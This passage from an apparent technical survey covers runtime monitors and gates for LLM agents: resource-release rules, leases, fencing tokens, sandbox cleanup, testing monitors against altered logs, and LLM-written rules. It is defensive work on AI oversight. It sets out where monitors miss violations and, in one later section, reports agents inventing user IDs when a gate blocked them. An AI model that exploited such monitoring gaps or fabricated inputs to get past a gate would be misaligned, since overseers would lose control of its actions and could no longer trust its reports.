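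Inserting actions is more useful for agents. The host program can let A's calls run immediately and add the missing close(A, f2) just before `end`. This changes only sessions that would otherwise break the rule. It works only if the host program is notified before the session ends, which doesn't happen in a crash. The host program must also be able to make the releasing call. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't insert an action if it lacks a secret key that the action requires.

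### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to end the session | No normal ending while the agent holds something | The agent may never release it; a crash bypasses the check |
| Remind the agent | Nothing | The agent may ignore the reminder or release the wrong thing |
| Release on the agent's behalf | Release, if the host program is running and the call succeeds | The agent may lose unsaved work |
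| Grant only leases | Release by a set time, even if the agent and host program have both crashed | The lease may expire while the agent is still working |

Refusing to end the session works best when combined with a reminder to the agent. When the model returns text without a tool call, the host program checks which resources the agent still holds. If there are any, the program adds a message to the prompt, such as "You still hold f2 and c7. Save your work and release them", and continues the loop. Without that message, the model might repeat its final answer.

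The agent often has information that the host program lacks, such as whether the changes to f2 are worth saving. But a reminder doesn't let a monitor enforce more rules. Schneider found this for monitors that can notify a program of a violation instead of stopping it. The host program should therefore limit the number of reminders. After two or three, it can release the resources itself, for example with a rule on AgentSpec's task-end trigger.

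The host program can revoke a credential like c7 as soon as the session ends, without reminding the agent first, because the credential contains no unsaved work. For a sandbox with an hour of uncommitted code in it, a reminder is well worth another model call.

The host program should record its own releases before it writes end(A). If it closes f2 before ending the session, the automaton for the release rule returns to `idle` and the rule passes. In the opposite order, the automaton goes to `error` and stays there. Each release event from the host should also include a field such as `by = host`. Without it, an agent that never closes anything would appear fully compliant in the log, and nobody would notice until the host program failed to clean up.

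### Cleaning up after the session

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *ThunderAgent* that sandboxes left undeleted can fill a system's disk. They ran many coding agents at once with vLLM, a program that runs language models, and Kubernetes, which manages the containers for the tools. This setup kept the sandboxes of finished tasks, so disk use grew in proportion to the number of finished tasks until it exceeded the system's capacity. A sandbox for OpenHands, one of the coding agents they tested, averaged more than 10 gigabytes, so a hundred finished tasks would leave behind over a terabyte.

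ThunderAgent keeps a record for each task, listing the tool environments the task uses. When a task's status changes to "terminated", ThunderAgent deletes the task's sandboxes and frees its network sockets and compute slots. Because the records show which tasks use an environment, ThunderAgent can keep a shared environment until no task needs it.

With this teardown, disk use stayed nearly constant. Kang and colleagues report savings of up to 4.2 times, but the ratio depends on how long the test runs, because disk use keeps growing in the other system. The nearly constant disk use is better evidence that the teardown works. However, the teardown starts only when a task terminates, so an agent that hangs keeps its sandbox.

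Deleting a sandbox too early can destroy the result of the task. Suppose a user closes the browser while an agent is working. The agent continues in its sandbox, but the server process that would have saved its transcript is gone. TanStack's *Reaping & Retention*, documentation for a software library that runs agents in sandboxes, describes a cleanup function for such runs. Each time the function runs, it does the following:

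1. It lists the runs that nobody is watching.
2. It cancels those that have exceeded a time limit. For the others, it reads the end of a journal inside the sandbox to find out whether the agent has exited.
3. If the agent is still working, or the function can't tell, it leaves the run alone.
4. If the agent has finished or the function has cancelled the run, it brings the run's record to a final state, saves the transcript and then destroys the sandbox.

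Reading the journal doesn't change the run. Resuming each run for a few seconds to see whether it finishes would be simpler, but the library would then mark an unfinished run as aborted and remove it from the list for cleanup, so the function would never destroy the run's sandbox.

The library doesn't schedule this function. If an application never calls it, finished transcripts may never reach the message store, and sandboxes may cost money indefinitely.

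Cleanup can fail too. If the provider returns an error when the function tries to destroy a sandbox, the library reports `reclaim-failed` and never tries again, because the run already counts as finished. It also deletes its record of the sandbox, since a record of a sandbox that no longer exists would break the user's next request. TanStack recommends setting an idle timeout at the provider as a backstop. A team could also keep a separate list of failed deletions and retry them until the provider confirms each sandbox is gone.

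Files and databases raise similar problems. If an editing tool keeps changes in memory, closing the file without saving discards them. If an agent leaves a database transaction open, the host program can either undo it, which loses the agent's changes, or commit it, which may publish an incomplete update. Undoing it is usually safer, because someone can run the task again.

### Leases and late writes

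None of these cleanup programs work if the machine they run on loses power. A lease solves this problem because the service that grants the resource also ends the grant. The agent's host program has to renew the lease in time or lose the resource.

Suppose the lock service grants L1 for eight seconds at a time. A takes the lock at second 3, so its lease expires at second 11 unless the host program renews it. If A's machine fails at second 4, B can still get the lock at second 11 without anyone having to release it manually.

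But A may be slow instead of dead. It could send a write just before its lease expires, and the network could deliver it after B has taken the lock. Checking the lease before each write doesn't fully solve this, because the delay can occur between the check and the write.

A fencing token prevents such a late write from causing damage. It is a number that the lock service increases with every grant. The holder sends its token with each write, and the storage service rejects any token lower than the highest it has received. In this variation on the example log, L1 protects a shared record:

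| Second | Event | Without tokens | With tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A takes L1 | – | A receives token 1 |
| 11 | A's lease expires and B takes L1 | – | B receives token 2 |
| 11.3 | B writes to the record | accepted | accepted; highest token is now 2 |
| 11.6 | A's delayed write arrives | accepted, and may overwrite B's work | rejected, because 1 is less than 2 |

Several details matter for this to work:

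- The storage service has to check the tokens. If only the lock service knows about them, they have no effect.
- B should send its token when it reads the record, not just when it writes. Otherwise A's late write could arrive between B's read and B's write, and B would overwrite it without having seen it.
- The lock service has to keep its counter on disk. If the counter went back to 1 after a restart, the storage service would reject the rightful holder.
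- The host program should attach the token, because a model might leave it out or copy an old one from the conversation.

If the lock service includes a rising sequence number in its replies, that number can serve as the token. But tokens don't help with an email or a payment unless the receiving service checks them. If it doesn't, the host program should make sure A's process has stopped before B takes over. If the host program can't reach A's machine, it may have to leave the lock unavailable until a person decides what to do.

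Choosing the length of a lease is difficult because tool calls, such as those to compilers and remote services, often take an unpredictable amount of time. Kang and colleagues describe this problem in Continuum, a system that keeps an agent's cached model data in GPU memory for a predicted time while a tool runs. If the prediction is too short, the system has to recompute the data, and if it is too long, the memory stays idle.

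If leases are short and renewable, nobody has to predict how long the whole task will take. The host program can renew the lease while A is making progress, up to a fixed maximum. If it renewed the lease on a timer regardless of what A was doing, a stuck agent could hold L1 for as long as the host program kept running.

### Adding time limits

If no agent may hold L1 for more than eight seconds, the rule is:

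```
G ∀a ( acquire(a, L1) → F≤8 release(a, L1) )
```

F≤8 means "now or within the next eight seconds". A takes L1 at second 3 and doesn't release it until second 12, so it breaks the rule as soon as second 11 has passed. B takes the lock at second 13 and has until second 21 to release it. The log runs to second 30 and shows no release by B, so B breaks the rule too.

When a monitor notices these violations depends on what wakes it up:

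| Monitor wakes up for | Notices A's violation | Notices B's violation |
|---|---|---|
| A timer set at each acquisition | just after second 11 | just after second 21 |
| Every event in the log | at second 12 | at second 22 |
| Acquisitions, releases and session ends | at second 12 | at second 30 |
| Events that name L1 | at second 12 | never |

Without a timer, the monitor detects A's violation only when A releases the lock, which is too late to do anything about it. It detects B's violation only because A happens to use c7 at second 22. If both agents had hung, the monitor would have received no further events and raised no alarm, even though that is when an alarm is most useful.

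The time limit also settles the case of B and L1, which the session-end rule left undecided. B's hold on the lock is now a final violation, whether B is still working or crashed at second 14.

The rule with a time limit is a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop agents still can't enforce it. Schneider uses a similar example, in which nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. Stopping the program doesn't prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. If the limit counted the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program would prevent a violation, but A would still hold the lock that B needs. The timer therefore has to trigger a release. The simplest way is to give the lease the same length as the time limit.

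A warning before the deadline gives the agent a chance to finish. The model can read the warning only between tool calls, so an eight-second limit leaves little time for one. If an agent needs a lock while a test suite runs, a limit of several minutes with a warning halfway through would be more practical.

Some cleanup programs check time limits only at intervals. If TanStack's cleanup function runs every 30 minutes and the limit is also 30 minutes, an abandoned agent may run for almost an hour. TanStack recommends running the function much more often than every 30 minutes and basing the limit on how long the agent's slowest legitimate tasks take. If a coding agent sometimes needs 20 minutes, a 30-minute limit is tight and an hour is reasonable.

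### Detecting stuck tasks

AgentRM, a resource manager by She, uses a time limit to free execution slots held by stuck tasks. Each slot lets one task run, and the system has a fixed number of them. She reports analyzing more than 40,000 GitHub issues from six agent frameworks and describes six issues in detail, all from the OpenClaw framework. In one, background tasks took every slot and a user's message waited more than six hours. In another, finished subagents kept their slots for over eleven minutes, blocking later requests until someone intervened. These issues show that such failures happen, but not how common each type is, because the paper gives no counts by type.

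AgentRM looks for stuck tasks every five seconds. If a task has been hanging for more than 30 seconds while holding a slot, AgentRM tries to recover it, and if that fails, it terminates the task and frees the slot. She tested this in simulations with different workloads:

| Workload | Tasks | Stuck without AgentRM | Stuck with AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Sudden burst | 30 | 1 | 0 |
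| High load | 280 | 29 | 7 |
| Frequent failures | 63 | 20 | 5 |
| Changing rate limits | 149 | 15 | 4 |

The number of stuck tasks fell from 29 to zero according to the paper's abstract, and from 27 to zero according to its introduction. In the results, only the high-load workload had 29 stuck tasks, and seven remained. The abstract's other improvements, such as a 168 percent increase in tasks completed per minute, match the results for the workload with frequent failures. Under high load, that increase was 68 percent.

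AgentRM still left far fewer stuck tasks than the alternatives in the three harder workloads. But the simulation set in advance how often tasks would hang, and it assumed that a stuck task has a 50 percent chance of recovering when AgentRM retries it. The results depend partly on that recovery rate. On a real system, a program can't easily distinguish a stuck tool call from a slow one, so a 30-second limit could terminate an agent that is just waiting for a long test suite to finish.

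A time limit is also an indirect fix for the bug with the finished subagents. The host program receives each subagent's result when the subagent finishes, so it can free the slot immediately. It needs the time limit only for tasks that never return a result.

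## Testing the rules and the monitor

A monitor can apply its rule correctly to every event and still give a misleading result if the rule doesn't match what the team wants. The team therefore has to test the rule as well as the monitor.

### When the rule is wrong

The rule that an agent must identify a customer before it accesses the customer's records passes on the example log, because neither agent accesses any records. That pass is no evidence that the agents follow the rule. To find such cases, a program can check each log again with the required part of the rule replaced by "false":

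```
G ∀a ∀c ( access(a, c) → false )
```

This version holds only if no access occurred. If a log passes both versions, nothing triggered the rule, so the program should report "not triggered" instead of a pass. If 1,000 sessions pass but only 12 contain an access, only those 12 provide evidence. A rule that never triggers in thousands of sessions may cover a rare situation, or it may name an event that the recorder never logs.

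A legitimate handover causes the opposite mistake. If A passes f2 to B, the release rule reports a leak by A even though B closes the file. Recording a release by A and an acquisition by B prevents this, but if the log breaks off between those two events, f2 disappears from the list of held resources. A rule with a transfer event doesn't have this gap:

```
for all r

free  --  acquire(h, r)                         -->  held
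held  --  transfer(x, y, r)  if x = h   h := y  -->  held
held  --  release(x, r)      if x = h           -->  free
held  --  end(x)             if x = h           -->  error

initial state: free          accepting state: free
```

This automaton works only if a resource has one holder at a time. If two agents can open the same file, r should be a number that identifies each acquisition, not the file. The host program also has to refuse transfers to an agent whose session has ended. Otherwise the monitor waits for an end event that has already happened and never reports the leak.

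Some resources should outlive the session. If a user asks A to set up a test server and leave it running, the monitor reports a leak every time under the release rule. Exempting all servers would also hide the ones A started for its own tests and forgot. Transferring the server to a longer-lived owner, such as the user's project, keeps it on record. The host program should record the transfer only after the user confirms it, because an agent that could record transfers by itself could mark everything it still held as permanent. The project has no end event, so the server also needs an expiry or review date.

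A release can also fail. Suppose A asks the credential service to revoke c7, and the service returns an error. If the recorder writes the call as a release, the monitor reports a pass while c7 still works. RAS-Eval, a framework for testing the security of agents by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, records the call and its return as separate events. In its language, a successful revocation could be written like this, if the tool's reply has a field named `success`:

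```
(return[name] = revoke & return[content][success] = TRUE)
```

Requiring a sign of success is safer than excluding a known error message. The authentication rule by Kamath and colleagues excludes the reply "Error: user not found". With this condition alone, any other error would count as an identification. The rule still works because it also requires the reply to match the ID of the order's owner.

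Even a reply that reports success may be wrong, and RAS-Eval can check the environment directly with read-only commands during the run. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a script creates an unauthorized directory and a later step deletes it. Neither the text log nor the final state shows the violation, but a check between the two steps finds the directory. A similar check for c7 would test whether the credential still works.

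RAS-Eval adds a final state to the finished trace that contains no events and repeats forever, then runs a model checker on the result. Because the trace is now infinite, the checker can decide even the plain rule G(open → F close). If f2 is still open when the log stops, no `close` can follow.

### Altering a clean log

People who know the policy have to write test logs for handovers, lasting resources and failed releases. A program can produce many other tests from logs that are known to be clean:

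1. Confirm that the monitor passes the clean log.
2. Make one change to a copy of the log.
3. Decide from the policy, without running the monitor, whether the altered log breaks a rule.
4. Run the monitor and compare its verdict with that answer, including the agent and resource it names.

The example log isn't suitable as it stands, because A leaks f2 and c7. A monitor would report a violation on almost every altered copy, whether or not it detected the change. Adding four events makes the log clean:

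```
18  unlock(B, L1)
24  revoke(A, c7)
26  close(A, f2)
31  end(B)
```

The log now has 16 events, including five acquisitions and five matching releases. The test uses every possible change of four kinds:

- **Deletion** removes one of the five releases.
- **Duplication** repeats one of the five acquisitions directly after the original. The copy gets a new identifier, so it counts as a second acquisition.
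- **Swapping** exchanges two neighbouring events, which gives 15 altered logs. The timestamps stay in place, since a monitor that sorts by time would otherwise undo the change.
- **Renaming** changes the resource in one event to a name that occurs nowhere else. Twelve events name a resource, including the refused request.

The table shows how many violations each of three sets of rules catches. The basic set is the release rule with its three transitions. The stricter set also forbids an agent from using or releasing a resource it doesn't hold, or acquiring one it already holds. The full set adds the exclusive-lock rule.

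| Change | Altered logs | Logs that break a rule | Basic | Stricter | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a release | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Duplicate an acquisition | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap neighbouring events | 15 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Rename a resource | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 26 | 17 | 25 | 26 |

The basic set misses every duplicate because it ignores a second acquisition. Its total of 17 out of 26 (65 percent) is less useful than the separate rows because it depends on how many changes of each kind the tester makes.

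Only five of the 15 swaps matter:

| Order after the swap | Basic | Stricter | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| B takes L1 before A unlocks it | missed | missed | caught |
| B unlocks L1 before taking it | caught | caught | caught |
| A uses c7 before receiving it | missed | caught | caught |
| A uses c7 after its revocation | missed | caught | caught |
| A's session ends before A closes f2 | caught | caught | caught |

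The other ten swaps, such as exchanging the two start events, are harmless. Renaming the lock in B's refused request is also harmless. The resulting 11 logs test for false alarms, and none of the three sets raises one.

The stricter set can also lead the monitor to report a mistake sooner. If the test renames f1 to f9 in A's `open` event, the monitor using the basic set reports at second 30 that A leaked f9. With the stricter set, it reports a violation at second 8, when A closes f1 without having opened it.

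Some faults appear only when a test makes two changes to the log. Deleting end(A) from the clean log leaves the verdict unchanged, because A has released everything. If the test also deletes close(A, f2), the monitor can only report f2 as undecided. Changing the outcome of each release in turn to "error" gives another five tests. A recorder that ignores outcomes will fail them. Altering the log cannot reveal a resource that the recorder never recorded.

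### Counting false alarms

A false alarm rate that looks tiny per event can be high per session. Suppose each event has a probability p of causing a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a session with n events is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If p is 1 in 10,000, a session with 200 events has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, and a session with 2,000 events has an 18 percent chance. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day, agents leak something in five of them, and the monitor catches all five. With 200 events per session, about 20 other sessions also raise an alarm, so about one flagged session in five contains a leak. With 2,000 events per session, the share falls to about one in 37.

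False alarms often cluster. At the example rate, the 1,000 sessions of 200 events produce about 20 false alarms. All 20 could come from one session in which a tool opened 20 temporary files and the recorder missed their closings. The rate per event would be the same, but a reviewer would have to examine one session instead of 20, and fixing one tool would remove all the alarms.

The rate per session also matters more for a gate, because one wrongly blocked call can stop the agent from completing its task. If 300 independent clean sessions produce no false alarm, a team can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. The 11 harmless logs above are far too few for such an estimate, and they all come from one session.

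### Turning ordinary language into rules

Someone has to translate the company's policy into formal rules before a monitor can check anything. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the written policy, then ran the ordinary retail tasks with Qwen3-8B as the agent. Every session obeyed the rules, and the agent completed 42.11 percent of tasks. Both results were the same as with handwritten rules. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones and tended to include extra checks that rules for other tools already covered.

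The matching task scores suggest that both sets of rules had similar effects in these sessions. The 100 percent conformance adds little evidence, since any working gate conforms fully to its own rules. The model also received descriptions of ready-made functions, such as one that compares a refund's payment method with the original. It had to choose and combine these functions, but a team with a new set of tools would have to write them first.

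Ordinary tasks are also a poor test of whether a rule is too permissive, since most customers don't try to break it. The researchers' adversarial tasks would be more informative. In two of them, a customer tries to change an order's payment to a gift card that isn't in the account. A rule that only checks for the text "gift_card" would allow the change.

Cohen and Peled used language models to produce entire monitors in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (2024). The model replaced the conditions in an English sentence with q1, q2 and so on, translated the sentence into past-time LTL, split the formula into its parts and wrote a Python monitor. Cohen and Peled tested the translation step on 30 difficult sentences adapted from a set written by experts.

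| Model and method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a list of operators | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 570 examples | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 with the list and three examples | 43% |
| Gemini with the list and three examples | 47% |
| GPT-4 with the list and three examples | 93% (28 of 30) |

One of GPT-3.5's errors would be easy to overlook. The sentence required q1 at all times, and required q2 to be false whenever q3 was true. With H for "at every event so far", the correct formula and the model's version were:

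```
correct:   H(q1) ∧ H(q3 → ¬q2)
model:     H(q1) ∧ (q3 → ¬q2)
```

Without the second H, the monitor checks the "whenever" part at only one event. A test log whose violation occurs at that event would not reveal the mistake.

### When a model checks its own translation

Cohen and Peled had the model check its work at several points. One check counted the variables in the formula and compared the count with the tree of its parts, and another did the same for the operators. With these checks and up to ten attempts, GPT-4 correctly split all 30 formulas, compared with 25 without them. But both checks compare the model's later work with its own formula, so they don't detect when that formula mistranslates the original sentence.

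Test logs written from the English sentence can catch more, but only if the model understands the sentence correctly when it writes them. Suppose a policy requires an agent to "close the file after each edit", and its author means that the agent must close the file before editing it again. There are at least two ways to write this:

```
lenient:   G(edit → F close)
strict:    G(edit → X(¬edit U close))
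```

If the model uses the lenient reading, it may give `edit, edit, close` as an example of a log that obeys the policy and `edit` as one that breaks it. The monitor's output matches both labels, so the check passes despite the mistake. The policy's author would label the first log a violation and find the error immediately.

In Cohen and Peled's data, GPT-4 wrote 90 logs meant to obey a sentence, and 78 of them did. It wrote another 90 meant to break one, and 85 did. Cohen and Peled also ran a complete test on 15 sentences, comparing each monitor with an established tool on 1,000 random traces. They report that 94.34 percent of the monitors were correct, but no whole number out of 15 gives that percentage. The nearest possible result is 14, or 93.3 percent.

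The model's own check of the 15 finished monitors was right about 11 and wrongly rejected the other four. It missed no translation errors, but only about one monitor was faulty, so the experiment can't show how often the check would miss them. The four mistaken rejections show that the check wasn't very reliable.

A better method is to get two independent translations and have a program search for a short log on which they give different verdicts. For the file policy, it would find `edit, edit, close`, and the author could decide which verdict is right without reading either formula. The search can't reveal a misunderstanding that both translations share, so the author should also label a few logs chosen independently of the translations.

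Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, recommend research on this kind of comparison. They also collect results from other translation benchmarks:

- On Planetarium, a benchmark for writing planning problems in a formal language, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1 percent of the time but the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2 percent of cases.
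- NL2Spec, a 2023 tool for translating English into temporal logic, was right 44.4 percent of the time on its own and 86.11 percent when a person helped to clarify the sentence.

These percentages aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. Newer models may also do much better. Planetarium's tasks describe a starting situation and a goal rather than rules about agents. Still, both results support having a person check what a rule means, since a program that checks only syntax would miss most of these errors.

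Mistakes in generated rules can also affect agent benchmarks. Fu and colleagues used language-model agents to create 200 ordinary tasks and the formal rules for checking whether an agent has completed them. The checker always gives the same verdict for the same trace, which makes results repeatable but also repeats any mistake in a rule. Fixing the rule removes the mistake from all later runs.

### What the published evidence covers

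The survey covers studies from 2022 to May 2026. Dantas and colleagues compare seven systems that check or restrict agents. They credit five, including AgentSpec, with explicit tests of rules about the order of actions, although AgentSpec's rule language has no operator for "earlier". Agent-C addresses credentials only in part, and the other six don't address them at all. "Credentials" here means whether an identifier supplied by the agent is genuine, not whether anyone revokes an access token afterward. Only AgentProof covers interactions between agents, such as handovers, and only in part.

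The survey reports no test of a release rule and doesn't mention release in its nine main claims or ten open problems. It has no category for release rules, so an individual study might include one without the survey showing it.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence "very low" for seven of the nine main claims, meaning that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. One of these claims, based on two studies (Agent-C and AgentSpec), is that monitors based on temporal logic achieve 100 percent conformance in closed domains.

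The survey also describes a study by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) in which a gate on τ-bench stopped up to 94 percent of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they invented user IDs when the gate blocked them. By contrast, Qwen3-8B completed 42 percent of the ordinary retail tasks under Agent-C while obeying the rules, up from 11 percent without a gate. These results show that counting blocked calls isn't enough to test a gate. The studies used different models and gates, so it's unclear which difference accounts for the gap in completion rates.

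The survey is useful for finding studies but less reliable on their details. It describes Agent-C as not reporting how many tasks were both safe and correct, but Kamath and colleagues measure this as "utility". It lists Agent-C's running time as unmeasured, but their paper gives the time per task. One reviewer selected the 38 studies. In a later check, a repeated search found only 13 of them, along with 11 eligible records that the survey doesn't include.

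The closest tests of resource release in agents are AgentRM's simulations and ThunderAgent's disk measurements. Both measure whether cleanup works, not whether a monitor detects a missing release, so a team that relies on a release monitor has to test it on its own agents. In addition to altering logs, the team can leave a few tagged sandboxes running in test sessions and count how many the monitor reports. Unlike altering logs, this also tests the recorder.
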